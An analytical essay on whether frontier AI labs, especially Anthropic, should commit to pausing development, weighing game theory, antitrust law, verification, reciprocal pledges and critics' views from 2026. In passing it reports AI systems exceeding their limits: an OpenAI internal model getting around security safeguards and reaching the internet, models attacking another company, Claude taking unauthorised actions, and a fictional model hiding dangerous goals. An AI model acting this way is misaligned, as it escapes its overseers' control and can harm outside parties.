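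The pauses of 2026 used up far less of a lab's lead than this. In calendar time, six weeks is half of a three-month lead, but Lifland estimated that Anthropic's pretraining delay would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. A lab could make several delays like that without losing its position, but a rival who knows how little the lab gave up has little reason to respond with a longer delay of its own.

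Fear of China is a weaker objection to a short pause than to a long one. Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei that the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to hold China back, such as restricting its access to advanced chips.

### What the labs say they want

The July 2026 employee letter, which Mowshowitz reproduces in full in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, is the broadest evidence of what people at the labs want. The letter warns that AI could soon speed up AI research until nobody can understand or control the results. It says every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down unilaterally, and asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing AI research.

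OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. According to Axios, Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its wording. The signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, along with Google DeepMind's head of AI safety. By Andrew Trask's count, which used staff numbers from LinkedIn, support was very uneven:

| Company | Signatures | Share of staff |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 546 of 5,567 | 9.8% |
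| OpenAI | 350 of 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google DeepMind | 199 of 10,219 | 1.9% |

Mowshowitz noted that Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX, was missing from the letter. If xAI is the company least willing to stop, the letter provides no evidence of what would persuade it to.

The letter also asks for less than a pause. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, that "they don't want a pause". They wanted the option to slow down later, with a third party's support. Some signatories went further. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that the labs must coordinate to slow down because "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally".

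Axios called this a classic prisoner's dilemma, but the letter fits a stag hunt just as well. In a prisoner's dilemma, labs need somebody to punish cheats, whereas in a stag hunt they need only assurance that the others have really stopped. In either case, labs would ask a government for help.

Anthropic's June report describes a stag hunt fairly clearly. Anthropic wrote that "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause" if developers had a way to verify one another's conduct and the others at or near the frontier verifiably did so too. But a company in a prisoner's dilemma might say the same, since it would gain if its rivals believed it and stopped.

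In September, the heads of the largest labs also sounded as though they were in a stag hunt. On the 12th, Amodei published an essay saying that the industry must improve its models' capabilities more slowly, and that this would take coordination at home and abroad. *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) reports that Musk responded, "Dario is right".

In an interview the day before, Altman was asked why he didn't get in a room with Amodei, Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis to agree on a plan. He replied, "I think that will happen." He also said that a 10% risk of catastrophe is unacceptable, and that OpenAI couldn't push capabilities much further without more progress on safety (Oreskovic, 2026, *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies*). But he had told his staff that week that it was unclear whether all the other labs would agree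 to a joint pause.

Siegler (2026) reports in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* that Hassabis had proposed a body to test frontier models across the industry, and that other AI leaders endorsed the proposal. This plan for common standards might lead to a halt if a model failed, but it is not an offer to stop.

These statements are more encouraging than what the same companies might have said a few years earlier. They are still cheap talk in Farrell and Rabin's sense, because none of the speakers had to stop anything to make them.

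### What rivals did when a lab slowed down

Three announcements in 2026 gave rivals a chance to respond:

| Announcement | What rivals said | What rivals did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI slows some training, August | Anthropic's own report found that its models needed no pause | No announced halt to match OpenAI's |
| Anthropic promises embedded evaluators and calls for slower progress, 12 September | Altman and Musk agreed | OpenAI paused some work that month, after an incident; six firms signed a voluntary accord |
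| Anthropic reveals its six-week delay, 30 November | OpenAI proposed shared standards and limits on superintelligence | No matching delay in the first few days |

Frontier model releases seemed to slow for a few weeks in August. Siegler compared this to a motor race under a yellow flag, when drivers must slow down and may not overtake, but he pointed out that the labs had no formal agreement. The lull could also have been a coincidence, since labs don't release models on a regular schedule.

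OpenAI's September pause probably wasn't a response, though it looks more like one. Yicai's *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发* (2026) reports that OpenAI later disclosed it had paused training and evaluation of its strongest models that month, which put it at a real competitive disadvantage. Lotz's *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (2026) reports that the pause followed an incident in which an internal model got around security safeguards and reached the internet without permission. OpenAI therefore had its own reason to stop. Altman did publicly back Amodei's call for pacing, and Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026) reports that he accepted the shift towards safety would have downsides.

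On September 29, President Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which was much milder than a joint pause. It was voluntary and covered internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

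Still, Amodei says the accord advocated steps similar to Anthropic's embedded evaluators. If Anthropic's example contributed to that, his Race to the Top had some effect within 17 days. But letting in an auditor is a much smaller sacrifice for a lab than halting a training run, and rivals have so far been much quicker to endorse the smaller sacrifice.

OpenAI answered Anthropic's November announcement within hours with an essay, *People must remain in control of the future*. In it, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Labs would relax the limits as safety methods improved, and would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each capability threshold. They also wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than build it if that meant people losing control. The essay did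 not commit OpenAI to delaying its next model, though as of 5 December the company had had less than a week to decide.

No lab has yet tried the kind of pause most likely to get a response, a long one modeled on Osgood's GRIT and announced in advance with an open invitation to reciprocate, so this record does not show that rivals would ignore every pause. Anthropic disclosed its delay weeks after it began, and OpenAI's August pauses were largely a clean-up after its own models had attacked another company. Rivals could reasonably see both as internal matters.

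The record counts against the more optimistic idea that labs are all just waiting for another lab to slow down first. If B in the earlier example needed to see only one competitor slow down, it had several opportunities to follow in 2026. Either the pauses were too small to count, or the labs want more assurance than one competitor can give them.

### A pledge to stop together

Protesters at the Stop the AI Race marches of March and July 2026 asked labs to pledge to pause if the other major labs credibly do the same. Labs should find that pledge easier to make than a commitment to stop first.

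A reciprocal pledge is less risky than a unilateral promise because the lab never has to stop alone. In the stag hunt table, a lab that stops first risks a payoff of 1. A lab that makes a reciprocal pledge gets 4 if everyone joins and 2 if they don't, so it loses nothing by offering. It also keeps its lead, since its competitors stop at the same time. Even a lab in a prisoner's dilemma does better when everyone stops (3) than when everyone races (2), although it would gain more by cheating.

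For the same reason, signing would be weak evidence of how much a lab was willing to sacrifice. A refusal would reveal more, because a lab that won't stop even if all its competitors verifiably do can't blame competition for its decision. It might still reasonably object to the wording or doubt the verification.

Anthropic has come closest to accepting in writing, with its June statement. But the company says only "we expect that we would," which falls short of a promise, and the statement applies only once somebody has built a verification system. Anthropic also says a meaningful pause would need labs in several countries, a harder condition to meet than one limited to American companies. In endorsing the July letter, OpenAI supported developing the tools for a joint slowdown but did not say when it would use them.

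Reciprocal pledges can also fail because of their wording. If every lab promises to stop only after the others have stopped, they can all keep racing forever without breaking their promises. The pledge has to take effect when the last lab on an agreed list signs it, or on a fixed date after that. Anthropic adds that a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates.

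The hardest part is proving that rivals have stopped. Anthropic's report says that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos, and that the incentive to cheat would be enormous because a lab that secretly kept going could inherit the lead. Countries have built verification systems for other complex technologies, including one for the treaty that banned intermediate-range nuclear missiles, but Anthropic notes that those took decades.

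However, verification wouldn't have to be perfect. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, if both labs agree to stop and keep to the agreement, each gets 3. A lab that cheats gets 4 if nobody notices, but if the other lab finds out and resumes racing, both get 2. Cheating is therefore the better choice only if the chance of discovery is below 50%. A larger reward for undetected cheating would raise that threshold, for example to 90% if the reward were 12 instead of 4.

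Embedded evaluators might provide that level of assurance at labs that let them in, but they would be much less useful against a lab running a secret project elsewhere or against Chinese companies that didn't take part.

### Why labs can't simply agree

Even if labs could verify a joint pause, American competition law might forbid them to agree on one. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements between competitors that restrain trade. Courts judge most such agreements under the rule of reason, weighing their benefits to competition against their harms. But they condemn a few kinds *per se*, without considering the justification. Felstead explains that agreements to limit output are a standard example, and that a joint pause is, in form, an agreement among competitors to stop developing and releasing products.

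A court that applied the rule of reason might still reject safety as a defence. An association of engineers once argued that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public, because price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court called this a "frontal assault" on the policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to AI labs, since the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall largely on people who had no part in any transaction. But a lab's lawyers would have to consider years of litigation, triple damages, class actions, and state attorneys general who could sue even if the federal government did not.

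The legal risk depends on how the labs organise the pause. In Alaga and Schuett's scheme, a formal agreement among labs carries the most risk. Separate contracts with a single auditor are easier to defend, but one company's failed test would still reduce another company's output. There is little legal risk if each lab decides for itself under public pressure.

Commitments, duties to notify, inspections and penalties for cheating make a joint pause believable, but they also make it legally dangerous because they would help prove in court that the labs had an agreement. The law therefore pushes labs towards vague, unenforceable promises, which outsiders have the least reason to trust.

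A lab that pauses on its own avoids the antitrust problem because Section 1 of the Sherman Act applies only to agreements. It could also publish its reasons and let competitors decide for themselves. A reciprocal pledge, in which a lab offers to pause if others do, probably carries more legal risk than a lone pause but less than an explicit agreement. One lab's public offer looks fairly safe, but if several labs issued matching offers after private talks, a regulator might infer an agreement.

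Competition law gave the labs good reason to ask Washington for help in July, and gave Amodei good reason to write in September that some forms of coordination "will require government support". But it doesn't explain why no lab has paused for long on its own.

The government could remove the antitrust obstacle in two ways. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission have opened a joint inquiry into their guidance on collaboration between competitors, and Felstead suggests the agencies could issue new guidelines explaining when a safety pause would come under the rule of reason. Congress could go further and require labs to stop when their models cross specified thresholds. Labs that stopped because the law required it wouldn't be conspiring, so most of the antitrust problem would disappear.

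In June, Felstead considered legislation the cleanest solution but the least likely in the near term. It looks somewhat more likely now that control of Congress is about to change and Amodei wants the government to be able to block frontier training runs that pose an unacceptable risk to the public. Under such a law, a careful lab wouldn't have to guess whether its American rivals would stop too, because they would have to.

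## Whether refusing to promise a pause discredits a lab's mission

Until a law tells labs when to stop, they decide for themselves, and Anthropic, the lab that talks most about safety, has withdrawn its promise to stop alone. Some critics think a refusal like this undermines the lab's whole reason for existing. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. Building frontier AI exposes everybody to a risk of catastrophe, so a lab needs a very good reason to do it.
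2. A safety-focused lab's reason is that it will act differently from less careful rivals.
3. The clearest way to act differently is to stop when the danger grows too great, even if rivals carry on.
4. A lab that won't promise to stop gives outsiders no good reason to expect that it would.
5. Outsiders therefore shouldn't accept the lab's reason for building frontier AI.

The argument has two gaps. Stopping may be the clearest way for a lab to act differently, but not necessarily the only one, and a lab could stop without having promised to. Most defences of Anthropic rely on one of these gaps.

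### What the critics say

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) comes close to making the full argument. Writing as So8res (2026) in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, he says he isn't sure whether it is moral to build a technology that threatens everyone because you think you can do it more safely than the competition, but he is sure that if you do, you have "an even greater responsibility to do everything in your power to *change the circumstances*".

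Other critics focus on the lab's promises. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, said that whenever an AI company promises to do something safe and expensive later, "they renege as soon as the bill comes due". He could recall one exception: Demis Hassabis turned down higher offers for DeepMind and sold it to Google, which had agreed to an ethics board. Mowshowitz, who quotes him, argues that "reality does not grade on a curve", so he objects to Anthropic's plan to do at least as well as its competitors.

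Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September, disputed that a safety-focused lab behaves any differently from other labs. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reports his view that Anthropic's staff understand the danger but are "locked in a race to get there first" because they think no rival would be as responsible.

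Most of these critics want labs to stop, which is different from wanting them to promise to stop. Oliver Habryka thinks Anthropic should stop scaling and campaign for a pause, but he told Mowshowitz's readers that stopping because of the old policy "would be weird". He thinks the company would look as if it had accidentally taken itself out of the race and now wanted to hold everyone else back.

### The race to the top

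Amodei's main defence is that a lab can act differently from its rivals in its daily work without pausing. He says he founded Anthropic on the theory that its existence could make AI less dangerous overall. It would publish safety techniques, set an example that rivals felt pressure to copy, and tell the public about the risks. He insists that this "race to the top" doesn't mean rushing to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI, although Coxon's description of the staff closely resembles that.

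Some of Anthropic's critics accept part of this defence. Mowshowitz credits Anthropic's first policy with getting OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write their own frameworks, an idea that California and New York later put into law. CA23, who considers Anthropic's strategy deeply flawed, thinks the company has probably improved some competitors' safety practices and that commercial success is extremely useful for influencing policy.

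But Dubach (2026) points out in *Two Anthropics* that labs might have written similar frameworks because they all faced the same pressure from regulators. Mowshowitz also sees a possible flaw in Amodei's method of asking new recruits to tell other companies why they chose Anthropic. People who want a job there have a reason to praise whatever the company is known for, so rivals may get a false impression of what researchers care about.

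Whether the race to the top justifies the lab depends on how the lab's presence affects everyone else. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that only the first dangerously powerful AI matters, and that without the lab, a rival would build it with a 30% chance of catastrophe. If the lab joins the race, it has a one-in-three chance of building that AI first, in which case the chance of catastrophe would be only 15%.

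| How the lab's presence affects its rivals | Rivals' risk | Overall risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| They copy some of its safety practices | 25% | 21.7% |
| It has no effect | 30% | 25% |
| They hurry, and take less care | 40% | 31.7% |

The lab lowers the risk below the original 30% in the top two rows and raises it in the bottom one. The break-even point is a rival risk of 37.5%. Nobody can measure the rival risk anywhere near precisely enough to know whether it is above or below that, so two honest people could easily disagree about whether the lab should exist.

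A June 2026 forum post, *What if Anthropic unilaterally paused capabilities*, argues that it matters little which lab gets there first. If solving alignment just takes a smart enough AI, whichever lab is in front will solve it, since even a reckless company doesn't want to lose control of its own models. If alignment is really hard, it makes no difference which lab "pushes us over the cliff". The argument works in these two extreme cases, but Amodei presumably has in mind a case between them, where a careful lab would succeed and a careless one would fail, and the post doesn't show that this case is unlikely.

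The race to the top also fits rather badly with refusing to promise a pause. If rivals copy any responsible practice that helps Anthropic recruit, they might copy a pause promise too. Mowshowitz notices a similar tension in Karnofsky's position. Karnofsky thinks governments find it much easier to require things that labs already do, which looks like a reason for labs to commit to more. A defender could reply that only practices that demand little of a lab spread. In 2026, rivals were much quicker to endorse embedded evaluators than to delay their own training, which supports that reply.

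The journalist Garrison Lovely, also quoted by Mowshowitz, thinks that once a lab decides the race is better with it taking part, "you can never decide not to race". That is too strong, because a lab in the bottom row of the table ought to leave the race. But its leaders would first have to conclude, from evidence that will always be ambiguous, that their own company was making the world more dangerous. So the race to the top could be a good justification, but outsiders can't easily tell whether it still holds. A pause promise with a clear trigger would give them something to check.

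### Is an honest refusal better?

Karnofsky and GovAI's reviewers prefer an open refusal to a promise that the lab would break. It's hard to dispute that the refusal is more honest, and that honesty gives outsiders some reason to believe what the lab says next. But it doesn't fill either gap in the critics' argument. If a lab truthfully says it isn't prepared to bind itself, outsiders learn that they can't count on it to stop.

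A candid lab that refuses to promise a pause could still say when it thinks pausing would be right. Mowshowitz mentions that Karnofsky has written a private document on when he thinks a unilateral pause would be a good idea. Karnofsky worries about binding a company to the wrong thing, but he could publish the document with a note saying that it binds nobody, and he has said he may turn it into a public piece. Outsiders could then at least compare what Anthropic does with what one of its senior people thought it should do.

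I.M.J. McInnis, a commenter whom Mowshowitz quotes, argued that if competition forces a company to give up things that would help humanity survive, the company should say so loudly and publicly. On this view, labs are partly responsible for the lack of political will, because their public statements contribute to it.

Amodei has since answered some of this criticism by calling for a slower pace and binding legislation. Soares was still dissatisfied in November, complaining that Amodei had changed the subject when an interviewer asked him in September whether he earnestly believed AI could kill all humans. Some of Amodei's staff are more direct. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, responded to Coxon's resignation by putting the chance of AI killing all humans above 10% within the next decade, and said the company didn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

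### "We would stop"

Amodei's November essay also includes what sounds like the missing promise. He writes that he believes it is possible to build AI safely, and adds in brackets, "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". The table compares this statement with the specimen clause earlier in this report.

| | Amodei's statement | The specimen clause |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What starts the halt | Anthropic stops believing that anyone can build AI safely | A model can break into three of ten named systems |
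| Who decides | "We" | The lab and an outside assessor, either of whom can start the halt |
| What counts as evidence | He doesn't say | Listed tests, with a missing result counting as a crossing |
| What stops | He doesn't say | Training, and nearly all use, within 48 hours |
| Does it matter if rivals carry on? | Apparently not | No |
| What ends the halt | Presumably a change of mind | The assessor's written confirmation |

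The row about rivals is the most surprising, because Anthropic usually argues that stopping alone would help nobody, but here Amodei says the company would stop and makes no exception for competitors. A commenter on *When AI builds itself Anthropic Institute linkpost* offers one way to reconcile the two positions. A lab nearly certain of doom has no reason to keep racing, because stopping can't make things worse. But a lab that puts the chance of doom between about 1% and 80% can justify carrying on if it thinks its own methods are better than its rivals'.

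That makes Amodei's condition extremely hard to meet. Someone who expected a 60% chance of catastrophe could still believe that safe AI was *possible*. Hubinger can think that the risk is above 10% and that Anthropic has no plan yet for superintelligence, and the condition would still not be met. People who ask for a pause commitment are mostly thinking of cases like these, where safety looks achievable but nobody has achieved it.

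It is also unclear what evidence would ever convince the company. A fictional scenario in the discussion of *Anthropic's pause is the most expensive alarm in corporate* imagines Anthropic discovering that a new model may be hiding dangerous goals. Within three weeks, 40% of the company is working on the crisis. Several attempted fixes fail, the lead over competitors shrinks to a month, and the staff are eager to repair one of the inconclusive versions and release it. Failed attempts to make AI safe rarely prove that it can't be done, and the scenario suggests that people in a company with an optimistic culture would struggle to conclude that another month of research wouldn't be enough.

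For dangers short of impossibility, Amodei's support for a pause depends on other countries pausing too. *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026) reported on 7 December that he would support a pause only as part of a verifiable global freeze that included China, and that he warned against the United States delaying alone.

His statement in brackets is therefore best read as a sincere-sounding intention. It has a little value, since employees can quote it back to him, but Farrell and Rabin would call it cheap talk. He could make it firmer without naming a technical test. For example, Anthropic could survey its alignment researchers every quarter, publish their median estimate of the chance that its next model causes a catastrophe, and agree to stop training if that figure passed 20%. The 20% threshold is invented and the estimates would be rough, but outsiders would know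 if the company had broken its commitment.

### Good faith shown in other ways

A lab can give outsiders a reason to trust it without making a promise, by accepting losses for its principles. Amodei says Anthropic has often given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead". The best-known case is its refusal to relax its restrictions on military use, which led to a contracting dispute with the government and a court fight. Last summer, after Claude took unauthorised actions, Anthropic also paused some of its training environments to add real-time monitoring and harden the sandboxes it tests models in. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported this a few weeks after the company argued that it had no immediate need to pause.

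Even Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of the AI industry, gave Anthropic some credit for the military dispute, writing that he "immediately saluted" Amodei. But in *There are no heroes in commercial AI*, Marcus concluded that Amodei isn't all that different from Sam Altman, partly because the Pentagon was using Claude for targeting before the dispute and even after it.

The sacrifice is also weaker evidence if it turned out to be good for business. The June forum post claimed that actions which seemed likely to hurt Anthropic's revenue, including the stand against the Pentagon, had helped more than they hurt because they made the company look like the "adult in the room". The post offered this as a reason to think a pause might not frighten investors. But if a company comes to expect such rewards, its sacrifices are no longer much evidence of its principles.

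A more basic problem with using these losses to predict a pause is that, in the Pentagon dispute, Anthropic refused certain uses of its models but went on building better ones. The dispute shows that its leaders will defend some limits against a very powerful customer, but not that they would leave the AI race. Mowshowitz nevertheless sees more hope in a lab taking a particular stand now than in its promising to take one later. On that view, a real pause of several months would answer the critics far better than any promise, which is mainly a substitute for people who can't wait to see whether the lab will pause.

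### No promise would be enough

Some people think the test is far too easy. Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, describes people at AI labs as willing to impose huge risks on others "without asking their consent". A promise to stop later doesn't give the lab that consent.

Others in forum debates compare the race to murder. They argue that if several people are planning to kill Bob, you aren't justified in joining them just because your attempt would be slightly less likely to succeed. Opponents reply that if you leave Bob alone, at least you haven't killed him and he may live, whereas if one lab stops building AI, another may cause the same catastrophe anyway. But every lab can use that reply, and if they all do, each treats the danger as somebody else's fault.

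The test is still useful despite this objection, because maintaining a credible commitment to pause could be necessary for legitimacy even if it isn't sufficient. People who reject frontier AI development altogether would still prefer that the labs they oppose had such a commitment.

Eli Tyre takes a middle position in *Some thoughts on what would make me endorse an AGI lab*. He thinks a careful commercial lab could be worth having, because some important research requires many varied training runs. For example, most companies' models nearly always answer "octopus" when asked for a favourite animal in one word, and Tyre would like researchers to be able to find out where in training this comes from, then do the same for traits like a willingness to lie.

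But he would endorse a lab only if it was visibly preparing to stop:

- Its executives would say in most interviews that all companies may need to pause, and would plan to ask the government for a global halt.
- New employees would hear on joining that the default plan is to pause one day, and that their shares might then collapse in value.
- Technically competent people who own no shares would decide when.
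- The lab would repeatedly publish its current thinking about which capabilities are dangerous, and say explicitly that this isn't binding.

Tyre also wants a record of honesty and good judgement, and security strong enough to stop rivals and governments from stealing the research. He deliberately leaves out a promise to stop now if all other leading labs agree to stop, because he thinks further scaling has scientific value and the right place to stop is a judgement call. One commenter guessed that every existing lab would fail his list, though Anthropic might argue that it meets part of it.

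Tyre's list is a better guide to whether a lab would pause than the wording of the lab's policy. Giving the decision to people without shares and getting thousands of employees used to the idea take much longer than writing a pause clause. A lab could still do everything on the list and then decide not to pause, so these steps make a promise more believable but don't replace it.

### Should governments decide instead?

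Another view is that nobody should ask companies for such promises. Tham (2026), in *Is Anthropic hallucinating when it calls for an AI development break?*, argues that any effective guard rails will have to come from the United States and China. PauseAI, a campaign group, is building a public movement in several countries to make government action more likely. If a government can stop every lab at once, a single lab's promise may look like a distraction.

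The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) doubts that governments could bring about a pause. It argues that the hard part is getting rival states to commit to a shared institution, which research into verification won't solve. It adds that an effective pause would require monitoring and controlling computing worldwide. If this is right, governments may never arrange a pause, and what labs do on their own matters more.

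It is reasonable to think that elected governments should decide how much risk the public runs. That principle applies to going ahead as well as to stopping, because a lab that trains a dangerous model before any government has approved the risk has made the decision itself. The principle therefore does not excuse a lab for carrying on in the meantime, and it arguably supports a promise to pause until a government has decided.

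### What a refusal shows about motives

A lab's refusal doesn't show that its leaders are greedy or insincere. The researcher known as davidad, whom Mowshowitz quotes, thinks racing is the right choice in 2026 and gives the best chance that things go well for most people now alive. A legal analysis in Lawfare supports Anthropic's view that a lone pause would achieve little. A well-intentioned person with these beliefs would refuse to promise a unilateral pause.

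On the other hand, *Fighting scope and frame control from the frontier labs* criticizes safety researchers for treating the labs as good-faith actors whom one should simply question and debate. It suggests they do this partly because the two groups mix socially and most lab employees are known to be decent people. The warning is fair, because a company with decent employees can still behave badly. But assuming bad faith would be no more accurate, and legitimacy depends mainly on what the lab would do, whatever its motives.

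Refusing to promise a pause reveals little about whether a lab is sincere about its mission. As a rough example, suppose an outsider thinks a lab is equally likely to be sincere or insincere. Suppose also that 80% of sincere labs would refuse, because they fear binding themselves to a mistake, and that 95% of insincere labs would. A refusal should then lower the outsider's confidence that the lab is sincere only from 50% to about 46%, while a promise should raise it to 80%.

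But if labs can delete their promises, an insincere lab risks little by making one, so more of them would. If 25% of insincere labs promised instead of 5%, a promise would *lower* the outsider's confidence to about 44%. All these numbers are invented, but they illustrate why passing the test means little unless the promise has features that make it hard to break, such as an outside judge and a notice period for changes.

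### Does the test pick on Anthropic?

A commenter on Mowshowitz's post was distressed that the AI safety community punishes Anthropic for breaking its promises more than it punishes OpenAI "for laughing at the idea of safety". If critics only criticize labs that claim a safety mission, a lab can avoid criticism by not claiming one. xAI, for example, has made hardly any promises.

Some of the difference is reasonable, because the test is about whether to believe a particular justification and so applies only to labs that offer it. But a lab that doesn't offer it still exposes everyone to the danger, and has no safety-based excuse for doing so. If Anthropic fails the test, it loses its claim to be an exception, but failing doesn't make it worse than a company that never tried to be one.

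OpenAI should face the same scrutiny, because it also says it is building AI for humanity's benefit. ControlAI's *Anthropic did not call for a pause on AI* accuses OpenAI of changing its position to suit the audience. Altman told Congress in 2023 that regulating AI was important, but by 2025 the company was warning that regulation would weaken America's advantage over China. In 2026 it endorsed Illinois bills, including one that would largely shield it from liability. Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly".

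A test based only on written promises would rank OpenAI above Anthropic, because OpenAI's framework still contains a duty to halt, though with exceptions, while Anthropic's policy no longer has a general one. Few of Anthropic's critics would conclude that OpenAI is more trustworthy. Most people evidently, and rightly, judge labs by more than their promises.

### Where the two sides part

Much of the disagreement is about how hard the technical problem is. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic looks great to people who believe the problems are difficult but solvable with its approaches. For people who think the problems are much harder than that, he writes, "things look rather grim for everyone", and Anthropic can be the best lab available and still not be good enough. Amodei, who is in the first group, thinks the right choices can make the risks very small, so he expects a careful developer to be worth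 having.

The two sides also disagree about several narrower questions, some of which evidence could help to settle:

| Question | Defenders of refusing | Critics | What could change minds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Does a careful lab make its rivals safer or more hurried? | Mostly safer | Mostly more hurried | Rivals' records of why they adopted a practice or brought a launch forward |
| Would a lone pause achieve anything? | Very little | It might start a wider halt | A long pause, announced in advance |
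| Can anyone write a good trigger years ahead? | Probably not | Well enough | Checking old triggers against what later models did |
| Would the lab stop without a promise? | Yes, if things looked bad enough | No | What it does when stopping is expensive |

On the last of these, Mowshowitz expects Anthropic to use its competitors as an excuse to go ahead almost regardless of the risk. He has promised to say publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever pauses for an extended period and gives up something important to do so, and he asked his readers to remind him if he doesn't.
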